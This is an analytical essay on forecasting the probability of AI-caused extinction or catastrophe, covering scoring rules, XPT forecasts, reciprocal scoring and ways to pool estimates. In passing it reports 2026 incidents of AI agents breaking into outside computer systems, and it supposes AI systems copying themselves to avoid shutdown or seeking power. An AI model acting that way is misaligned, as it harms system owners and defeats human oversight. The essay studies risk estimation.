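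A proper test of probabilities below 1%, using 3,300 forecasts, would cost about $1,800 to $5,500 at the study's rate of $0.55 to $1.68 per question. It would be harder to find 3,300 independent rare events. The data series behind ForecastBench could supply thousands of questions about extreme movements in prices or economic statistics, but one financial crisis could cause hundreds of those movements at once. FRI plans to add quantile questions, in which forecasters give the value that an outcome has a given chance of exceeding. These could test small probabilities if they include extreme enough values.

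## Forecasts that resolve late or never

A forecaster could forecast thousands of rare events well and still never be scored on a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it if humanity died out. If humanity survives, the XPT's longest-running questions stay open until 2100, when a forecaster who was 40 during the tournament would be 118.

### Paying for a correct answer

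A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters can collect their reward whatever happens. Suppose an organiser pays 1 − (p − o)² dollars, where p is the reported probability of extinction and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q can collect only if humanity survives, so the expected payment is

(1 − q) × (1 − p²)

If forecasters can be paid only when humanity survives, they can expect to earn the most by reporting a 0% chance of extinction, even if they believe the chance is 20% or higher. Concern for reputation doesn't fix this, because nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the XPT awarded most of its prize money for other things, including correct forecasts of events that might come before extinction, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange.

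In a betting market, a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100 should trade near zero even if every trader believes the risk is 10%, because no one would be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives has some value, but a buyer at the end of 2026 would wait 74 years for the money. At 3% interest, a guaranteed dollar at the end of 2100 is worth about 11.2 cents to that buyer. Subtracting the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% extinction risk leaves the price at about 11.2 cents, and subtracting the experts' 3% lowers it to about 10.9 cents. Trading fees, or a small chance that the market closes before 2100, could easily change the price by more than this difference.

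The price of an extinction contract can also stay too high. If the survival contract costs 97 cents and the market pays no interest, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can make 3 cents by 2100, or about 0.04% a year. Almost any savings account would pay more, so traders who think the price is wrong have no reason to correct it.

One way round this is to pay the worried person first. A sceptic hands over $100 now, and the worried person repays a larger sum later if the world still exists. Someone who expects a 20% chance of extinction within four years should be willing to repay 25% more than on an ordinary loan, which is enough to make the bet serious. For a 3% risk by 2100, the fair premium is about 3% in total, which is tiny compared with the risk that the borrower's heirs won't repay.

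The XPT's catastrophe questions are better in this respect, because up to 90% of people would survive and could collect a payout. But the survivors would have to agree on what caused the deaths.

### Was it AI?

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills a billion people. We could attribute the deaths to AI, because the group couldn't have designed the virus alone, or to engineered pathogens, because the virus directly caused them. The same argument could arise over a nuclear war that began when an AI system misread radar data.

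The rule for what counts as an "AI catastrophe" can change a forecast a lot. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of three catastrophes: AI systems attacking people directly, the release of a virus designed with AI, and a nuclear war caused by an AI error. If no two of these can happen together, the forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe is 1%, 2% or 3%, depending on how many of them the rule includes. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore appear to disagree by a factor of three.

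Lowering the threshold for catastrophe doesn't help resolve forecasts. Losses of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic in the 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative. If automated trading systems started a market panic and frightened investors made it worse, economists could argue for years about how much of the loss AI caused.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes disputed answers to much simpler questions. It uses the idea of a "clairvoyance test", under which a question is clear enough only if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. One question, from 1988, was whether India would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons. India had exploded a device in 1974 but hadn't declared itself a nuclear power, and it carried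 out five more tests in 1998. Treating India as a declared power from 1988 made no visible difference to the average Brier scores for five-year forecasts. Changing the answer about the China-India border raised the average for 25-year forecasts from 0.15 to 0.17.

These effects are small because each average covers dozens of questions. A dispute about an AI catastrophe would affect the one question that matters most. If a forecaster had given the catastrophe a 2.13% probability, the XPT superforecasters' median for 2100, the log score would be 0.02 if the question resolved no and 3.85 if it resolved yes.

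### Accuracy over 5 to 25 years

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of expert forecasting, Tetlock asked specialists about subjects inside and outside their fields, such as whether a party would keep its majority or a country's growth would speed up. Specialists struggled to beat forecasters from other fields, and to beat base rates when predicting changes in leadership, policy and the economy. Accuracy also fell the further ahead they forecast.

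Most of the book's "long-term" forecasts covered three to five years, so it couldn't have proved that forecasting further ahead is hopeless, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, adds that accuracy had fallen less by year five than he had assumed from others' descriptions.

The 2023 study scored forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 but couldn't fully check until 2022. The forecasts covered two topics chosen because they change slowly. The Brier scores in the table are averages over the three periods.

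| | New nuclear powers | Border changes and secessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 42 | 40 |
| Share where a change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

When the nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts, so their advantage didn't come from predicting danger everywhere. They spent about a minute on each country. On borders, experts had no advantage, and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast.

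The samples were small, with four nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997. The study is also almost useless for judging very small probabilities, because forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%, so forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would both have been recorded as zero. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero.

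Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they gave forecasters a good chance of success by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A published commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, describes the horizons as medium-term, and 25 years is less than a third of the time between the XPT and 2100.

The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war are a closer parallel to AI catastrophe. Tetlock asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within various periods:

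| Period | Experts on nuclear proliferation | Non-experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war had happened by 2022, so the experts scored better than the non-experts. If one had started in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, with an average log score of 3.21 against the non-experts' 2.63.

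The two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years are almost the same, so the experts' better record is also no reason to expect a safer century. The experts gave 5% for ten years and 40% for 100 years, which is consistent with a constant yearly risk. The non-experts gave 13% for ten years, which would imply 75% over 100 years if the yearly risk were constant, but their forecast was only 42%. Either they expected the risk to fall or they didn't adjust enough for the longer period, a mistake the study found was common.

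### What older forecasts can teach

Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for older forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found he could learn very little from them. Many were too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count.

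Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone who got half their predictions right was perfectly calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Few of the old studies compared the forecasts with those of a simple rule, so we usually can't tell whether the correct ones were impressive or obvious.

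Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. Researchers checking a prediction about the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Counting deaths after a global catastrophe would be much harder than counting people in a rich country in peacetime.

As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies had ever gone back to score the forecasts. Tetlock's forecasts could also have gone unscored. According to the acknowledgements of the 2023 study, the article might never have been written without Muehlhauser's prodding.

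This evidence gives little help in deciding whom to trust about AI, though it doesn't show that long-range forecasting is impossible. AI experts may resemble the nuclear experts, whose knowledge of weapons programmes remained useful for decades. But an AI catastrophe could depend mostly on politics and chance, as border changes seem to, and technical knowledge would then be less useful. Forecasters also had past cases to learn from on the nuclear and border questions, which they lack for AI catastrophe. Muehlhauser doubts that Tetlock's results apply even to forecasts made by Muehlhauser's own employer, partly because some of those forecasts concern events that have never happened.

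### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring tries to give people a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody can resolve in time. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a version with two teams:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Everyone predicts the median forecast of the other team.
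3. The organiser calculates each team's median.
4. Each person's prize depends on how close they came to the other team's median, using the squared distance.

For example, suppose two teams estimate how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The five members of Team A answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, a median of 3%. Team B's members answer 0.5%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 10%, a median of 4%. Each forecaster can be scored the same day on the squared difference between their answer and the other team's median. The member of Team A who said 5% was off by one percentage point and the member who said 20% was off by 16, so the second member's squared error is 256 times as large.

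The hope is that people will answer honestly because they have nothing better to aim for. If I expect the other team to look for the truth, my best guess about their answer is my best guess about the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a stable Schelling point, meaning one that people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can also settle on a low-effort answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. A lazy guess is zero, a quick web search leads to 100 million, and serious work leads to 500 million. If all three say zero, they win, and none of them gains by working harder.

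This changes if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three will always do the work, even if they don't know it is Anna, because they can only match her answer by doing the work too. But the argument also assumes that everyone who works hard will expect other hard workers to reach the same answer. That assumption may be close enough to the truth for pandemic deaths, but for AI extinction, people spent months on the arguments and still disagreed by a factor of more than 100.

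### The experiments

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. The researchers randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups and offered each group prizes of $100. The first group could win by being accurate, the second by matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by luck.

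The median score was −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the third, on a scale where lower is better. The difference between the first two wasn't statistically significant, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts instead of only the middle one, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than rewarding accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61). The 17 superforecasters who took the same survey scored −0.87 on the first measure, so the choice of forecasters affected scores more than the method of rewarding them.

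The second study used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many American lives various Covid policies would save, a question that nobody could resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records ranked 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate with each other, but their rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecasts implied that masks for everyone, a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save more than 40,000 lives that year.

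Agreement between the teams did not guarantee accuracy. Their median forecast for total US deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but there had been nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Later research supported some of their policy rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked highest.

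### Does it reward conformity?

The obvious objection is that reciprocal scoring pays people to say what others believe. Karger and colleagues include a model of this in their paper. If a forecaster's own estimate is m, the estimate they expect from others is g, and they care about accuracy and the prize with weights α and π, their best answer is

f = (αm + πg) / (α + π)

Honesty doesn't conflict with winning the prize when a forecaster's own estimate equals the forecast they expect from others. But if a forecaster believes the risk is 20% and expects the others to say 1%, the two goals conflict. The forecaster's best answer is then 10.5% if both goals matter equally to them, or 2.9% if the prize matters nine times as much as honesty.

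In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at 15%, which is small, but these forecasters had similar records and were forecasting something they could study with data. I expect a bigger problem with AI risk, where many people know that their views are unusual. They may also have a well-known number to copy, such as the 5% in the XPT's background materials, which two teams could have settled on without doing any work.

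Karger and colleagues reply that teams of forecasters with strong records have less reason to expect bias from each other. They also answer the worry that forecasters will ignore private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use it. This answer works for facts but less well for arguments, because the other team may know an argument and find it unconvincing.

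It is better to ask people for both their own forecast and their prediction of others' forecasts, as the XPT did, so that they can state an unusual belief without losing the prize. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call pairing a long-range question with a reciprocal one "shadowing". They treat the result as a silver standard, to be trusted only where it reduces noise or bias or helps predict real outcomes. They also say that accuracy in predicting others' forecasts is highly correlated with accuracy in predicting real outcomes, at least in the short run.

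In the XPT, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts also gave the lowest probabilities of AI risk, according to a comment in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. This is some evidence for low estimates if people who are good at predicting forecasts are also good at predicting events. But the pattern could also arise because superforecasters, who gave low estimates, were good at predicting one another, and because, as Karger and colleagues found, the people most worried about AI overestimated others' forecasts.

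The scoring formula could have added to this. Suppose the true median is 0.38%. A guess of 0.01% is 38 times too low and a guess of 5% is 13 times too high, but the squared error in percentage points is about 150 times larger for the high guess. If the organisers measured errors this way, people who guessed too low risked only a small penalty. Measuring the distance in log odds would treat the two directions more equally.

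Accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions showed no relationship to forecasters' beliefs about long-term risk, so the reciprocal scores wouldn't lead me to lower an estimate much.

### What 2030, 2050 and 2100 can settle

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The most interesting one for AI is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

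Naming a judge avoids having to define AGI. Muehlhauser thinks this approach could make almost any vague forecast precise, though it would often not be worth doing. But the forecast then depends partly on how Bostrom would judge, so someone who expected AGI by 2030 could still give a low probability if they thought he would be cautious about saying it had arrived.

A question can resolve "yes" at any time before its deadline, but it can resolve "no" only once the deadline passes. The table shows how strongly each answer would favour one group's median over the other's.

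| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio favouring experts if yes | Ratio favouring superforecasters if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 | 1.09 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 1.003 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | Nobody left to score it | 1.01 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 1.11 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | Nobody left to score it | 1.03 |

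If humanity survives to 2100, someone who began with even odds between the two extinction forecasts will end up only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' forecast. Both groups thought survival was very likely, so survival is only weak evidence for one forecast over the other. Most of the evidence about which is better will therefore have to come from events before then.

A "yes" on AGI would be strong evidence that the experts judged the timing better. It would be weaker evidence about the danger, since the superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance even when they assumed AGI by 2070. Other AI questions for 2030 cover US spending on computer research, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and the size of the labour force in rich countries. These should help show whether AI is changing the economy as well as passing tests.

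The 2030 results will also show whether the people who were accurate over two or three years are still accurate over eight. They will cover more climate questions, as well as questions about nuclear weapons and disease outbreaks. If the same people keep doing well across these topics, their views on 2100 will deserve somewhat more attention, though 2100 will still be 70 years away.

FRI's 2023 study has its own questions for 2030. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the sceptics saw about a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would also learn a lot from whether major powers fought a war lasting at least a year, perhaps because a war could speed up investment in dangerous AI.

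These commitments are useful because people can easily explain away a surprise afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools of thought to agree on such bets in advance, and to lose some reputation if they don't honour them. The sceptics have already said how much one finding would change their minds. The XPT's superforecasters could do the same for the AGI question by saying before 2030 how much a "yes" from Bostrom would raise their 0.38%.

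## Combining the evidence into a working estimate

An analyst who needs an estimate before 2030 has to combine base rates, arguments and forecasts that often imply probabilities differing by a factor of 100 or more. Many of the choices involved in combining them have no single right answer, and some change the result more than most evidence about AI would.

### What averaging does

Suppose five people forecast AI extinction by 2100 and answer 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is 4.7% and the median is 0.4%. Another common method, the geometric mean of odds, converts the probabilities to odds, multiplies all n of them together and takes the nth root:

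pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

This gives about 0.2%, so the same five answers support an estimate of 1 in 21 or 1 in 500, depending on the type of average. The table shows how each average changes if one person gives a different answer.

| Method | Original answers | Lowest falls to 1 in 10 billion | Highest rises to 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.7% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
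| Median | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.28% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one of the five people has the correct model and nobody can tell which. It also suits cost-benefit calculations, because the expected loss averaged over the five views is proportional to it. But the 20% estimate makes up 85% of the sum, so the mean depends mostly on how seriously to take that estimate.

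The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the forecasters have the same evidence and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. It also fits well with Bayes' rule, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the pooled odds whether the analyst updates the five forecasts before averaging them or updates the average. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 10.6% and averaging first gives 12.9%.

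The geometric mean's weakness is that it is very sensitive to differences between tiny numbers, and the XPT's answers contain many. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave estimates below Thorstad's one in five million. For the six who answered exactly zero, an analyst has to substitute another number. Using one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million changes the group's geometric mean by a factor of about four, and probably none of the six had a view on which was closer.

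The 29 AI experts' answers for 2100 are easier to average than their answers for 2030. Apart from two much lower ones, the answers for 2100 were spread fairly evenly between one in 1,000 and near certainty. The answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, so the geometric mean is a riskier choice for that date.

A median avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how extreme the extreme answers are. This is a good reason to use it for the XPT, where some people answered carelessly. The drawback is that it also discounts extreme answers from people who thought hard. McCaslin and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean for their groups of about eight, arguing that an apparent outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in the wider population.

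The same choice between mean and median arises when one person is uncertain about a probability. Someone might be equally unsure between 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, which have a mean of 3.4% and a median of 0.1%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that proper scoring rules reward reporting the mean, although the median might be closer to what we intuitively call the person's belief. For an event that can happen only once, though, the person should use the mean when deciding what to do.

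### Superforecasters, experts or both

The case for relying on superforecasters is their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all the XPT's extinction estimates, but would choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts' if they had to. Relying on that record means assuming that skill on questions lasting a year or two carries over to rare events decades away. The XPT's resolved questions don't support giving superforecasters extra weight, since superforecasters and experts tied on them overall.

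Experts deserve more weight if AI is changing so quickly that only people close to the research can follow it. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress support this a little. But the groups disagree mostly about what happens after advanced AI arrives, so the analyst must also assume that technical knowledge helps predict that. The analyst must assume, too, that the experts who joined the XPT were no more worried than experts in general.

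Giving the two groups equal weight assumes that they are about equally reliable and that their errors partly cancel out. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger argued against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the two medians. Three superforecasters had told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If many others stayed away for that reason, the median for superforecasters in general would be below 0.38%. Similarly, the experts' median of 3% may be too low because busy, worried experts didn't take part.

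The two groups' estimates also overlap a lot. A quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 1%, and a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. Another quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, so someone who decides to trust the experts still has to decide which ones.

### One estimate from start to finish

Here is how an analyst might estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

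1. Start with base rates. Freitas-Groff's averages for the 50 years after superhuman AGI appears were 0.032% and 3.75%, depending on the type of mean. FRI's LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, with a median date of around 2050 if it does. Multiplying by 80% gives 0.026% and 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 0.28%. *Judgement calls:* treating the two definitions of AGI as equivalent, acting as if AGI would arrive in 2050, and using the geometric mean.
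2. Add an argument. Carlsmith's premises imply a 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Raising the chance that the relevant systems are possible from 65% to 90%, to allow for another 30 years, gives 7.1%. If half of these catastrophes include extinction, the result is 3.6%. *Judgement calls:* the 90%, the half, and making no further deduction for a flawed argument because Carlsmith had already tried to allow for one.
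3. Add the forecasts. The XPT medians were 0.38% and 3%. Giving the groups equal weight and pooling their odds gives 1.1%, while the arithmetic mean would be 1.7%. *Judgement calls:* the weights, the pooling method, and using the XPT's groups at all.
4. Combine the results. Pooling 0.28%, 3.6% and 1.1% with equal weights gives about 1%. *Judgement call:* treating them as competing estimates of the same thing. Multiplying their likelihood ratios together would count evidence twice, because many forecasters had already considered base rates and read arguments like Carlsmith's.

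The next table repeats the calculation twice, once with all the choices leaning low and once with all of them leaning high. The low estimate from the argument uses the superforecasters' 1% total for Carlsmith's premises and assumes that 25% of these catastrophes include extinction. The high estimate keeps the 7.1% and assumes that 90% include extinction.

| Input | Low choices | Central choices | High choices |
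| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rates | 0.026% | 0.28% | 3% |
| Argument | 0.25% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Group forecasts | 0.38% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Combined | 0.13% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

The analyst could report "about 1%, or anywhere from 0.1% to 4% depending on how the evidence is weighed". Using arithmetic means at every step would have raised the central estimate to about 2.3%.

The range shows only how far someone can move the answer by making different reasonable choices with this evidence. It is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't cover everyone's views. The quarter of AI experts who estimate 12% or more are all above it, and many superforecasters are below it. The central figure of 1% is also less significant than it looks, because it falls roughly in the middle of inputs that the analyst selected.

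### Planning revisions in advance

To plan revisions, an analyst chooses events now and writes down how much each would change the estimate.

FRI's "conditional trees" study interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to find informative events. Interviewees gave their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise resolution rules, and eight sceptical superforecasters judged how informative the questions were.

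Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But even the most informative question for any date would be expected to resolve only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. That question was whether, by 2050, AI systems would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk.

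McCaslin and colleagues report "relative risk", the probability of extinction after an event divided by the probability before it. Dividing the odds instead gives the likelihood ratio.

In one survey, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to 6.21% if AI caused a million deaths and experts also agreed that pathogens capable of causing extinction would soon be feasible and fairly cheap to make. The probability rose by a factor of 6.6 (the relative risk), and the odds rose by a factor of 7.0 (the likelihood ratio). The two measures differ more when the starting probability is higher. The worried experts started at about 17%, so a relative risk of 1.9 for them corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

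The table applies likelihood ratios from studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to the working estimate of 1%. The middle row is FRI's invented example of a question that would be fairly informative for a sceptic.

| Event | Chance that it happens | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no | 1% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown (2023 sceptics) | 1% | 10 | 0.91 | 9.3% or 0.91% |
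| A fairly informative question (illustration) | 20% | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.4% or 0.41% |
| Developers have to try to shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it seeks power (worried experts) | 54% | 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.5% or 0.56% |

The first event would change the estimate most, but the sceptics thought it very unlikely, so they would learn almost nothing if it didn't happen. An analyst who thinks it has a 30% chance can't use their ratio of 10 unchanged. With that ratio, the event would raise the estimate to 9.3%, and a 30% chance of 9.3% already contributes 2.8% to today's estimate, more than the 1% total.

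The published averages have this problem too. The superforecasters gave an average chance of 16% to AI systems shutting many people out of things like banking, voting or travel by 2030, and their average relative risk was 13.4, meaning the event would multiply the probability of extinction by 13.4. No single person could consistently hold both views, because an event with a 16% chance can multiply that probability by at most 6.25. The high average came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven would barely have changed theirs on average.

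Multiplying the ratios for several events is also dangerous, because the events may share a cause. The superforecasters' average relative risks for the four events in their tree multiply to about 1,400, but when researchers asked them directly about a world where all four happened, they gave a relative risk of 10.7. Part of this difference comes from outliers like the one above, but asking about combinations directly is still safer than multiplying.

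Analysts should also decide in advance whether an event would raise or lower their estimate. A commenter on FRI's summary of the study asked why experts thought a serious warning would make extinction more likely, when it might frighten governments and companies into acting. FRI replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may not have expected this type of warning to produce a useful response. In the 2023 study, the worried group said that warnings involving many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates, mostly because people would react.

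Anyone can now make these forecasts on Metaculus, which has McCaslin and colleagues' extinction question, four of the most informative events, and questions linking them.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) puts the number of affected corporate and government systems in the hundreds. Incidents like these should prompt panels to check their estimates.

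No expert panel seems to have published a revised estimate by early October. FRI asked its LEAP panel about catastrophe in May and June, before most of the news, and in September insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article still relied on that survey as the best available attempt. The MIT FutureTech study came out in June, but its three rounds took place in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The Bloomberg article also cites the head of an Anthropic safety team, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. This is one person's view, and the article doesn't say whether the incidents had changed it.

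An analyst without a plan now has to choose a likelihood ratio after seeing the evidence. If break-ins like these were twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not, the working estimate would rise from 1% to about 2%. Someone who had expected them in either world should barely change the estimate. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard paper on AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that recent events had done a lot to provoke a public reckoning about AI risks. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models. A lasting response of this kind could offset some or all of the increase.

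The next plan could also include the paper's major AI-enabled terrorism incident, defined as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds, so officials may have to record whether an event met them.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think no estimate of this kind, however careful, should guide policy. They consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and reject each one for AI extinction.

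- *Inductive* estimates rely on past cases. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, which is good enough for their purposes. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are much further from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- *Deductive* estimates rely on a trusted model. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, and they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. The future of AI depends on technology and governance, for which no such model exists.
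- *Subjective* estimates rely on the forecaster's judgement. The forecaster doesn't have to explain the number, so a sceptic has only the forecaster's record to go on, and nobody has a record of forecasting anything similar.

An ordinary track record reveals little about how well someone forecasts rare events. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never forecasts below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. By one calculation, each forecaster would need to make around a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher under the log score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

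These numbers overstate the problem because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, detecting the overestimation with the log score would take about 100,000 questions by a rough calculation, including about 1,000 on events with probabilities below 1%. No human forecaster has a record nearly that long, but the overestimation is detectable in principle.

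The first two objections are stronger. Most of the judgement calls in the working estimate come from the lack of a good reference class or an agreed model, and the factor of 30 between its low and high versions measures how much that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government needs reasons it can explain to those its policy would harm, such as companies that benefit from open AI models. Restricting those models because of a 1% estimate is hard to justify if reasonable people could have reached 0.1%.

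They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In the new preface, they say they object to estimates of existential risk, not to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises FRI's LEAP panel and calls it extremely valuable.

Karger defends publishing forecasts by arguing that policymakers can't avoid them. Anyone who holds a hearing on AI extinction already assumes that the risk is large enough to discuss, but rarely says how large. He says published estimates give people a common starting point, even if both groups that produced them are wrong, because readers can say whether they are more or less worried and why. He compares the estimates to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have followed since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly fair, since economists soon learn what inflation was.

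This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but a weaker reason to base a decision on any one of them. Karger suggests trying both 0.3% and 3% in the calculation. If the decision stays the same, it doesn't matter which group is right. If it changes, the analyst should be much less confident in it. This was a problem for Matt Clancy's research on the returns to science, where the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

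Suppose a policy would reduce the risk of AI extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is, and a government is willing to spend $1 million for each life it expects to save. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the costs per life are:

| Extinction risk | Expected lives saved | If the policy costs $100 billion | If it costs $5 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | $125,000 | $6.25 million |
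| 1% | 8 million | $12,500 | $625,000 |
| 4% | 32 million | $3,125 | $156,000 |

The cheaper policy is worthwhile across the whole range, so the government can adopt it without settling the argument between superforecasters and experts. The $5 trillion policy is worthwhile at 1% and 4% but not at 0.1%, and the government cannot determine from the XPT's record which figure to use. The assumed one-tenth reduction in risk may be just as uncertain as the risk itself, and it cannot be estimated from a probability of extinction.

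Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates, but they are stricter and require a policy to do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. To meet that standard, the $100 billion policy would need other benefits, such as preventing ordinary cyberattacks. A commenter on their essay replied that because the risk is uncertain, policies should also work well if it is high. By the commenter's standard, a government that rejects the $5 trillion policy still needs a plan that would be adequate if the risk were 4%.

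It is harder to avoid choosing between estimates when a rule depends on an absolute level of risk. Karger gives the example of a government that wants the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 to be below 5%. It has already succeeded if the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% is right, but it would have to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' 12% is right. One of the 2023 sceptics thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high", and saw no reason for policy to treat them differently.
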